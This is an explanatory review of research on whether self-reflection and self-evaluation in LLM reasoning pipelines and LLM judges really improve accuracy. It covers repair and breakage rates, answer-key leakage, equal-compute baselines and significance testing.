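# Whether self-reflection and self-evaluation drive inference-time gains in LLM judges and reasoning pipelines

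## What reflection stages and self-evaluation filters do

A large language model (LLM) answers a question by generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can improve the answers by training the model further, or by leaving it unchanged and using more computation during inference, when the model generates an answer. For example, they may sample several answers to the same question, let the model use a search engine, or prompt it to check and rewrite its answer. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such techniques test-time scaling in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*.

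In a reflection stage, a model reviews an answer it has already produced and may revise it. The review usually involves self-evaluation, in which the model assesses whether its answer is correct, or which of its answers is correct. A self-evaluation filter is a rule that determines, from this assessment, whether to keep the answer, retry, escalate the question to a stronger model or a person, or withhold the answer. Developers build these steps into pipelines that solve reasoning problems and into LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare answers, usually in place of a human rater.

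### One question through a pipeline

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes full transcripts of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, working on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Christina needs gift bags for a birthday party. She has invited 16 friends, but a quarter of them will not show up, so she needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, or 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags. The bags cost $2 each, so she will spend $24.

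GPT-3.5 first subtracted the 4 absent friends from 16 to get 12, then multiplied by 0.75. This accounted for the absent friends twice and gave 9 bags and $18. The second prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replied that it had made a mistake, computed 16 × 3/4 = 12 bags, and got $24. When prompted a third time to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, it returned $24 again.

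The review in the middle contains a verdict, in this case that the first answer is wrong, and feedback, the written critique that the reviser receives with the verdict. Here GPT-3.5 was right that its answer was wrong but misidentified the error. It blamed its assumption of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is a condition of the problem, and never mentioned the double discount. The new calculation still came out right, partly by luck. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which the judge's reason for rejecting a text becomes the writer model's instruction for revising it, so a justified rejection with a bad reason misdirects the revision.

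The same prompts had different effects on other problems. In one, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. On review, it multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15, the number of four-yogurt packs, instead of by 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50. On a third problem, about counting sheep, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 260. Its review began with an apology for a mistake, then repeated the same sums and reached 260 again.

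All three transcripts show intrinsic self-correction, in which the same model revises its answer with no new information from tools, people or answer keys. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) use its two standard forms in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In the three-step form, shown above, the model answers, critiques its answer and then revises it. In the two-step form, the model gets its earlier answer back and revises it without writing a critique first. A pipeline that runs the model's code and feeds the error messages back to it is not intrinsic self-correction, because the error messages are new information.

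A pipeline can also produce several answers and choose among them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simplest way to choose. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning for one question, discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. The samples differ because the model runs at a non-zero temperature, which makes its choice of tokens partly random. Suppose five runs on the gift-bag problem end in 24, 18, 24, 32 and 24, where 32 comes from a run that bought a bag for all 16 friends. Self-consistency returns 24, and the model never judges whether an answer is correct. In the self-evaluating alternative, the model receives its own five answers in a prompt and picks the best.

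The possible gain from selecting among candidate answers depends on how often at least one of them is correct. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is. Pass@N is therefore a ceiling for any method that selects among N samples. If attempts at a question are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 0.99 for p = 0.6 and N = 5. If every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote over those five attempts is right only when at least three are correct, which has probability 0.68. Reaching the ceiling requires a reliable way to recognise the correct answer.

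The formula applies to each question separately. If a model always solves one question and solves another a fifth of the time, its average pass@1 is again 0.6, but its average pass@5 is only 0.84, because extra attempts add nothing on the first question. In practice, researchers estimate pass@N from a larger batch of samples, using a formula from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If c of n samples are correct, the estimate for k attempts is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. With 3 correct answers in 10 samples and k = 5, the fraction is 21/252, so pass@5 is about 0.92.

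*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this estimate assumes independent draws from the model. Successive revisions are not independent, because each prompt contains the previous answer, and a model that has written "$18" once may be more likely to write it again. Three rounds of revision therefore do not count as three attempts under pass@3.

Last, the designer decides when the loop stops, either by fixing the number of rounds in advance or by letting the model stop when it judges its answer correct. The second option is a self-evaluation filter. If the model accepts every first answer, it never revises and the pipeline amounts to a single attempt, which is easy to miss.

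### The same steps in an LLM judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, describes three formats. A judge may grade a single answer, grade it against a reference solution, or compare two answers and declare a winner or a tie. In a comparison, a judge might receive the gift-bag problem with the $18 solution as answer A and the $24 solution as answer B. It writes out its reasoning, perhaps redoing the arithmetic, and ends with a verdict such as "A is better".

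In self-evaluation, the judge reviews its own verdict instead of another model's work. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) call the same LLM a second time as a "second-level judge". The new prompt contains the original task and the judge's full reply. The model must label that assessment correct or not correct and, if it is not correct, supply a new explanation and verdict. Their judges classified single answers, for example as harmful or not harmful, but the procedure can also be applied to pairs.

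| Step | Reasoning pipeline | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| First output | "$18", with working | "A is better", with reasons |
| Review | The model looks for errors in its working | The model looks for errors in its reasons and verdict |
| Revision | "$24" | "B is better" |
| Choice among several | A vote over sampled answers, or the model picks one | A vote over sampled verdicts |
| Stop | After a fixed number of rounds, or when the model accepts | The same |

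A judge can also be called a second time without reviewing its first verdict. Because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. The gift-bag problem has a right answer, but for many judging tasks the only standard is what people preferred or how they labelled the answers, so researchers measure a judge's accuracy by its agreement with humans.

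### Where the designs came from

Two methods from March 2023 set the pattern for most later work. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an output, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the output using the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. Each rewriting prompt also includes all earlier drafts and critiques. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. *Self-Refine* aims for feedback that names a specific fault and a concrete remedy. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, useful feedback points to the loop and proposes the formula n(n + 1)/2.

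*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start over instead of editing a draft. An Actor attempts the task and an Evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a Self-Reflection model writes a short account of what went wrong and stores it in a memory, which usually holds one to three notes. The Actor tries again with the notes in its prompt, and the process repeats until the Evaluator accepts an attempt. The Evaluator was a hand-written rule, an LLM, tests that the model wrote for its own code, or a comparison with the reference answer. Shinn and colleagues named reliance on the model's self-evaluation, or on hand-written rules, as a disadvantage of the method.

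### What a gain could mean

If a developer adds a reflection stage and benchmark accuracy rises, it is still unclear whether the stage caused the rise and, if so, whether it did so because the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The stage could cause the rise even if the model lacks this ability, or fail to cause it even if the model has it.

If a model first solves 60 of 100 problems, a review stage could raise that to 70 even if self-evaluation contributed nothing. This would happen if the review prompt happened to explain the task better and the model redid all 100 problems without regard to its earlier answers. The model could also evaluate itself perfectly without becoming more accurate, by flagging exactly the 40 wrong answers and then replacing each with a different wrong answer. The flags would still be useful in a filter, because withholding the flagged answers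 would leave 60 answers, all correct.

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer at the start. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, which is clearly true for some tasks. Finding values that satisfy a long logical formula can be very hard, while checking a proposed set of values is routine. Checking is no easier in the gift-bag problem, where the obvious way to check $18 is to solve the problem again. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also distinguish between whether a model can improve its own best first answer and whether the final result beats other methods. An experiment that compares only the first and revised answers cannot settle the second question.

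Researchers test which part of a stage matters by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring what changes. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) does this with a system that finds useful theorems for computer-checked proofs. Normally, a judge reviews the set of theorems and can send the proof sketch back for revision up to three times. In the ablation, the system ignores the judge's verdict and passes on the first set, with every other component unchanged. Replacing a part can be more informative than removing it. *ReflectRM* (2026) compares a judge's specialised reflection step with an ordinary review-and-revise pass, to check that the step helps more than a second attempt alone would. Nemkova (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, splits reflection into four components and tests them under six conditions, because people widely assume reflection helps without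 knowing which component is responsible.

Ablations are needed because at least five other things can produce a gain that looks like successful reflection.

Using more tokens can raise accuracy even without self-evaluation. Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, while a plain answer takes one. In the example above, replacing a single attempt with a vote over five raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.68 with no self-evaluation. In Mirzaei's tests, repeated sampling matched or beat self-critique at equal compute. A fair test of self-evaluation therefore needs an equal-compute baseline, which is a simpler method given the same number of tokens.

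Reference answers can also leak into the reflection loop. In the Reflexion experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, each attempt was checked against the reference answer, and the agent could retry only when it was wrong. Under that rule, the yogurt answer of $75 would never have gone to review, so the pipeline would have kept the gift-bag repair and avoided the yogurt error. This leak would raise even a random guesser's score. Guessing among five options scores 20% on average, and allowing one retry on a different option whenever the answer key shows a miss raises that to 40%.

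A second attempt can easily improve on a first attempt that was set up badly. Kamoi and colleagues found that some Self-Refine experiments gave the model unsuitable instructions or wrongly labelled examples for its first answer, but proper ones for the revision. Formatting problems can have the same effect. If a program marks an answer wrong because the model ran out of tokens before stating it, almost any second call will help, whether or not the model can find errors in its reasoning.

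The second prompt may add new information. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt included a question about which were missing. Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first prompt to make the comparison fair. The second prompt's wording can also mislead the model. An instruction to find problems implies that there are some, which may be why the sheep review began with an apology for a correct answer. Huang and colleagues also tried a more neutral version, telling the model that its answer might be correct or incorrect.

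Finally, the same system gives different answers on different runs at a non-zero temperature. If it has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the difference in accuracy between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Shinn and colleagues used 100 questions for HotpotQA. With that many questions, two runs of the unchanged system could easily differ by as much as 5 points, so a gain of that size between one run without reflection and one run with it could be due to chance.

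## Counting the answers that a second pass repairs and breaks

The change in accuracy after a second pass is a net figure. If a reflection stage turns ten wrong answers into right ones and eight right answers into wrong ones, the number of right answers rises by two, the same as if the stage had corrected two answers and changed no others. To tell these cases apart, researchers score both answers to every question. Each question then falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong then right (a repair), right then wrong (a breakage), or wrong both times.

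The recovery rate is the number of repairs divided by the number of initially wrong answers. The harm rate is the number of breakages divided by the number of initially right answers. Suppose a model answers N questions with initial accuracy a. It starts with (1 − a)N wrong answers, so a recovery rate of r adds (1 − a)N × r right answers. It also starts with aN right answers, and a harm rate of h removes aN × h of them. Dividing the difference by N gives

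change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

This is bookkeeping, so it holds exactly for any set of questions on which the same rule scores both answers.

### The same rates at different starting points

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives all four counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. The model got 186 questions right both times, broke 44 right answers, repaired 381 wrong ones and got 708 questions wrong both times. Its right answers rose from 230 (17.4%) to 567 (43.0%). Its recovery rate was 35.0% (381/1,089) and its harm rate was 19.1% (44/230). The equation gives 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, a gain of about 25.5 percentage points. The gain was large despite the harm rate because the model started with so few right answers to break.

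For a model that starts at 90%, the same two rates give 0.10 × 0.350 − 0.90 × 0.191 = −0.137, a loss of about 14 points. Repairs and breakages cancel when (1 − a) × r = a × h, or a = r/(r + h), which is about 65% here. Revision at these rates helps a model that starts below 65% and hurts one that starts above it. Zhang's 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 14.2% to 24.3%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 71% down to 59%, even if the recovery rate is exact.

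Reitich (2026) states in *Correction and Corruption* that revision helps only if the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the initial accuracy. This multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the second pass repairs every error.

The table shows five of Zhang's settings. BoolQ is a benchmark of yes/no questions about a short passage.

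| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Repairs | Breakages | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even, r/(r + h) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27 | 31 | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91.5% | −0.3 |
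| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ had the same recovery rate as the smaller Llama model on GSM8K and less than a third of the harm rate. It still lost accuracy because 89% of its initial answers were right.

The 14-point loss above is an illustration, not a forecast, because a model that starts at 90% accuracy will seldom repair and break answers at the same rates as one that starts at 17%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, broke only 2.5% of its right answers. Strong models can also repair a smaller share of their errors, plausibly because the errors they still make are the hard ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%.

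The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich measured them when Mistral re-solved arithmetic problems after seeing another model's worked solution. Rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a new sample of the same mix with an average error of 0.8 points. When the new sample contained problems of only one level of nesting, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using a separate pair of rates for each level reduced it only to 3.8 points.

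Many papers publish only the total number of correct answers before and after the second pass. These totals still limit the possible numbers of repairs and breakages, as Reitich shows with a GPT-4 result from Huang and colleagues. Intrinsic self-correction on 200 GSM8K questions lowered the score from 191 to 183, so breakages exceeded repairs by 8. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so there were between 0 and 9 repairs and between 8 and 17 breakages. The recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In another experiment, the model revised only the answers that the answer key marked wrong, and the score rose from 191 to 195. No breakage was possible, so the model made exactly four repairs.

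### What a faulty first pass does to the gain

A starting score of 17.4% is far too low for Llama-3.1-8B. Meta reports 84.5% on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned version, which Zhang used, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Other first-pass scores in the study are also implausible as measures of ability. Llama-3.1-70B scored 35.5% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9%, while deepseek-math-7b-rl, a specialised model a tenth of their size, scored 79.5%.

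This could happen if the prompt elicits only a number, if a token limit cuts the working short, or if the scoring program misses the final answer. For one run, in which OLMo-3-7B scored 40.4%, Zhang documents a limit of 256 tokens per response and a raw prompt instead of the model's usual chat format.

A faulty first pass inflates the apparent gain in two ways. It increases the share of wrong answers, which is the factor (1 − a) in the equation. It also raises the recovery rate, because many of the added errors are on questions that the model can solve. If Llama-3.1-8B had started at its published 84.5%, a second pass with the same two rates would have lowered its score by about 11 points. The drop would probably have been larger, since the 35% recovery rate came from an unusually easy set of errors. The revised score of 43.0% is still only about half the published one, so a developer with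 this pipeline would do better to repair the first prompt than to add a second.

Even with a sound first pass, the recovery and harm rates would not show whether the model can recognise its errors. Suppose that half the questions are easy for a model, which solves them 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. A slightly better second prompt raises these figures to 95% and 20%. If the model ignores its first answer and starts afresh, accuracy rises from 50% to 57.5%, with a recovery rate of 27.5% and a harm rate of 12.5%. Fairly careful revision could produce similar rates.

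### Revision across 29 models

Zhang's full study tests 29 open-weight models on BoolQ (3,270 questions), GSM8K and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether a causal claim follows from a description of correlations). The models answered the questions, then revised their answers by intrinsic self-correction. Some combinations are missing, which leaves 82 settings, each pairing one model with one benchmark.

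Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Initial accuracy explains some of this difference. On BoolQ, 27 of the 28 models started above 80%, whereas on GSM8K 18 of the 28 started below 50%, so revision had far fewer correct answers to break.

Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. On BoolQ, Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Coin flips would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so the revised answers must have been mostly reversed or mostly unreadable to the scoring program, which counts a missing answer as wrong. The largest gain, 27.6 points, came from Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, which rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. Three unrelated first passes on that benchmark, by Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all scored exactly 84.77%. Most likely, each model gave the same answer to every question,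 and that answer is right 84.77% of the time. A revision prompt that only pushed a model towards the more common answer would produce a large gain without the model finding any mistakes.

Zhang also tested five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, holding the first answers fixed. The neutral prompt told the model to double-check its reasoning and not to change its answer unless the passage contradicted it. Two others pressed the model more strongly to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forceful switching instructions increased repairs but increased breakages more. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which had earlier split revision into the same four cases, also found that when prompts or examples made models better at fixing wrong answers, the models became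 worse at keeping right ones.

In most settings, a second pass repairs some answers and breaks others, so a developer might want to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained gates to select these answers. A gate is a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, that uses the first response to predict whether to run the second pass. Its inputs include the probabilities the model assigned to the response's tokens, the length of the response and whether the answer was readable. None of the inputs come from the revision, so a gate can save the computation needed to generate one.

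A gate should be compared both with always keeping the first answer and with always revising. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate raised accuracy from 17.4% on first answers to 43.6%, but always revising reached 43.0%. The gate's advantage over always revising equals the number of breakages it prevents minus the number of repairs it blocks, divided by N. The gate let through 369 repairs and 24 breakages. If these came from the same run as the earlier counts of 381 and 44, it prevented 20 breakages and blocked 12 repairs, a net gain of 8 correct answers out of 1,319, which matches the 0.6-point difference.

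Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ started at 80.8%, fell to 72.3% when it always revised, and reached 86.0% with a gate, which evidently separated many useful revisions from harmful ones. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the gate left accuracy at the initial 56.1% and so missed the entire 27.6-point gain from revising. Across all runs with a full set of inputs, gates beat both fixed policies in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Their median gain over the first answer was at most half a point on each dataset.

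Zhang then had a selector use development data to choose one of three policies for each setting: keep the first answer, always revise, or gate. On BoolQ it chose the gate in 24 of 28 settings. On GSM8K it chose to keep the first answer in 6 settings, always revise in 11 and gate in 11. On Corr2Cause it chose to keep the first answer in 3 settings, always revise in 8 and gate in 15. The chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings.

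These gate results are exploratory, for reasons Zhang reports. Matching question-by-question records survive for only two GSM8K settings, those of OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and not for the Llama-3.1-8B counts. Zhang could not link every gate score to a saved configuration or confirm that its training and test questions were separate, and three gates reported as revising every answer have scores that do not match those for always revising. An older set of plots shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, while the main tables show it rising to 36.1%. The models also ran under different prompts, token limits and temperatures, and the study includes no commercial frontier model. The study gives good evidence that revision both repairs and breaks answers, often in the same setting, but the exact size of any one gain is less reliable.

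The two settings with complete records also show that interpreting the counts requires some knowledge of the pipeline. OLMo-3-7B got 533 answers right both before and after the second pass, with no repairs and no breakages. Its prompt asked for a decision to keep or change the answer, and the program treated any unclear reply as a decision to keep. That rule largely explains the lack of harm. The program recorded 869 explicit decisions to keep and applied the default to another 432, so only 18 answers could have changed.

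### Tasks where checking is easy

Stav and colleagues report much better results, and the kind of task seems to matter. They tested five models, from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, on several benchmarks. One was SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. A solution is much easier to check than to find. Revision raised every model's SAT score, for example from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and removed about two thirds of the initial errors on average. It turned correct answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the SAT questions, but on up to 13.25% of the questions in two harder reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

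Stav and colleagues report repairs and breakages as percentages of all questions. Dividing repairs by the share initially wrong gives the recovery rate, and dividing breakages by the share initially right gives the harm rate. On SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 repaired 14.5 of the 21.3 points it initially got wrong, a recovery rate of 68%, and broke 0.4 of the 78.6 it got right, a harm rate of about 0.5%. On HLE, the same model's accuracy also improved significantly, from 13.5% to 20.0%, but it broke 8.5 of the initial 13.5 points, a harm rate of 63%, and repaired 15.0 of the remaining 86.5, a recovery rate of 17%. These HLE rates are not far from the 80% harm and 20% recovery of a model that ignored its first answers and got a random 20% right. Both accuracy gains are real, but only the SAT pattern looks much like a model checking its work.

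Two LLM judges rated each BBEH subtask for how easily a solver could verify an answer and how much reasoning the subtask required. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (rank correlations of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement). Subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, tended to show little gain or a loss. Claude Haiku 4.5's score also fell after revision in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. The model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped from 0.990 to 0.889. The BBEH correlations fit the idea that revision helps more when answers are easy to check, but the ratings are themselves model judgments, and the study does not compare revision with repeated sampling at equal compute.

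*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) reports a less favourable case. It tested eight models on an open-ended task with strict rules. The models had to produce puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each model had to write four new puzzles or, in a second version of the task, find four existing trick questions that are not in the test. Three LLM judges checked each puzzle for originality, clarity and a single correct answer, and a puzzle failed if any judge rejected it.

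For every failed puzzle, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. However, only failed puzzles got a second attempt, so breakages were impossible and the score could not fall. This is the answer-key leak from the Reflexion experiments in another form, with judges in place of the key. (Reitich reports an experiment with the opposite restriction. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, and it broke 100 when it also received material from another model. That design measures harm and cannot detect a repair.)

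If every retry had succeeded as often as a first attempt, the pass rate would have reached 0.230 + 0.770 × 0.230, or about 41%, without any reflection. The same calculation gives 31% for newly written puzzles, where the models reached 28%, and 49% for existing trick questions, where they reached 60%. Something beyond a second try may have helped on the trick questions. Weatherhead and colleagues also tested a retry with no advice, which did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, keywords and step-by-step instructions. A full explanation of the failure did better on average, but the difference was not significant in six of the eight models.

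When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time. Failures drawn at random from the same mix would have matched 74.7% of the time, so the advice did not push the models away from the faults it described. In one case o4-mini, an OpenAI model, chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly reasoned that it was not in the Cognitive Reflection Test. After reflecting on the failure, it produced the same riddle with the same justification. The judges' labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters, so the exact percentages are less certain.

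### Testing repairs against breakages

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired right/wrong results, also uses only the counts of repairs and breakages. It leaves out questions that were right both times or wrong both times because they don't show which pass is better. If the second pass made no difference overall, each change in correctness would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

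*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small example with 20 problems, of which a new method fixed 8 and broke 1. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the nine changes could occur in 512 equally likely ways, 10 of which contain at most one break. Including the 10 with at most one fix gives 20/512, or p = 0.039. At the conventional 5% significance level, this is just enough to conclude that the method helped.

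On GSM8K, the second pass repaired 27 of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers and broke 31. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time, so the net loss of four answers is no evidence that revision made the model worse. Some repairs may also be answers that the model had more room to finish, since 650 of the first responses and 546 of the revised ones ran out of their token budget during reasoning.

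On BoolQ, the second pass repaired 122 of Llama-3.1-70B's answers and broke 159, which is fair evidence of a small loss (p ≈ 0.03). For Llama-3.1-8B, it repaired 381 and broke 44. The p-value there is practically zero, so chance doesn't explain the gain. But the faulty first pass still might, because a badly set up first prompt produces lopsided counts as reliably as good self-evaluation would.

Pairing the two passes by question removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. With 58 changed answers among 1,319, chance alone gives the difference in accuracy a standard deviation of √58/1,319, or 0.58 points. Treating the passes as separate sets of questions would give about 1.03 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired calculation typically required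 about 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

The same approach gives a quick estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a small gain δ, roughly 7.85 × d/δ², where d is the share of answers whose correctness changes. The constant assumes 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If revision changes the correctness of 10% of answers, detecting a 2-point gain takes nearly 2,000 questions, more than the GSM8K test set contains. With 200 questions, the test would reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more.

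A second pass can change many answers and still produce a high p-value. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, points out that the test can miss effects that run in opposite directions on different cases. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5's second pass repaired 12.75% of the questions and broke 13.25%. More than a quarter of its answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy only moved from 35.0% to 34.5%. A gate that accepted every repair and rejected every break would have raised accuracy to 47.75%.

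### How many answers change without a second pass

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) count the problems a model gains and loses through self-training, in which it trains on its own outputs. To find out how many of these changes are noise, they also run the same evaluation twice on a copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, that has not been self-trained. Any gain or loss between those two runs must be an artefact.

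With one answer per problem, the unchanged model appeared to gain 6 problems and lose 9 out of 200 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved each about half the time, it gained 100 and lost 120. The model ran at temperature 0, which should in principle give the same answer every time, but servers process many requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the output. Between runs, 16 of 200 verdicts flipped with 64 requests in progress at once, and 4 flipped with one request at a time. Stav and colleagues therefore did not remove this source of change by running their reflection experiment at temperature 0.

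The control for a reflection stage is to repeat the first prompt with no review and count the resulting "repairs" and "breakages". McNemar's test already accounts for noise that is equally likely in both directions. By that test, 6 repairs against 9 breakages is not a significant difference (p = 0.61), although a report that the model "lost 1.5 problems for every one it gained" would sound alarming. The test does not correct the harm and recovery rates, however. Nine losses among 200 problems is comparable to the lower harm rates in Zhang's study, so without a rerun we cannot tell how much of the harm in that study came from the revision. Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran at temperature 0.6, where a plain second attempt would also have changed some answers.

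Sampling more answers reduces the noise. Xu and colleagues drew 128 per problem and recorded a change only when the success rate started above 50% and ended below 41%, or started below 50% and ended above 59%. On the set of 1,163, this cut the share of false changes from 18.9% to 0.8%. For one number theory problem, the single answer had gone from right to wrong even though the model's success rate was 89.8% both times.

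They also found that one control run is too few. They measured the model four times in their training experiments, and an unchanged model measured four times typically gained 10 problems and lost 8, rather than the 4 gained and 5 lost in a single before-and-after comparison. The model lost 106 and 88 problems under the two self-training methods, far more than repeated measurement alone would explain.

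Transition counts need more data than accuracy because only some of the questions contribute to them. All 1,319 GSM8K questions count toward Phi-4-reasoning-plus's accuracy, but only the 99 it first got wrong count toward its recovery rate. It repaired 27 of those, which is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 37%. Comparing two methods takes even more data. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether losses made up a larger share of the changes under one form of self-training than under another. To detect a difference as large as the one in their pilot, 42% against 54%, they needed about 249 changed problems per method, but the pilot's 112 problems had produced 24 changed problems.

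## Comparing against a baseline with equal compute and no leaked answers

A pipeline that revises only wrong answers cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. If it uses the benchmark's answer key to identify the wrong answers, its score overstates what users would get, because users who need the model don't have the key.

### What the answer key adds

The answer key can affect the revision process even if the model never sees it. In the Reflexion experiments on HotpotQA, a program used the key to decide when to stop, so the model retried only after a wrong answer. If the attempts were independent, accuracy after two retries would equal pass@3, even with useless critiques.

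Several early papers on self-correction reported gains when an answer key determined which answers the models revised. Huang and colleagues reproduced these gains, then removed the key and had the models revise every answer for two rounds. Their tests included CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Key decides when to stop | No key |
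|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain in accuracy with the answer key became a loss without it. The change was largest for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems makes it more likely to choose one of them. With the key, the program accepted right answers before the model could change them.

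They also kept the answer key but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options. The first guess has four options left and the second has three, so both are wrong with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Guessing therefore corrects half of the initial errors in two rounds, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%. GPT-3.5's own revisions did slightly better than guessing. GPT-4's did worse, correcting only about a fifth of its errors, perhaps because a model can repeat a wrong answer, while the random guesses exclude answers already tried.

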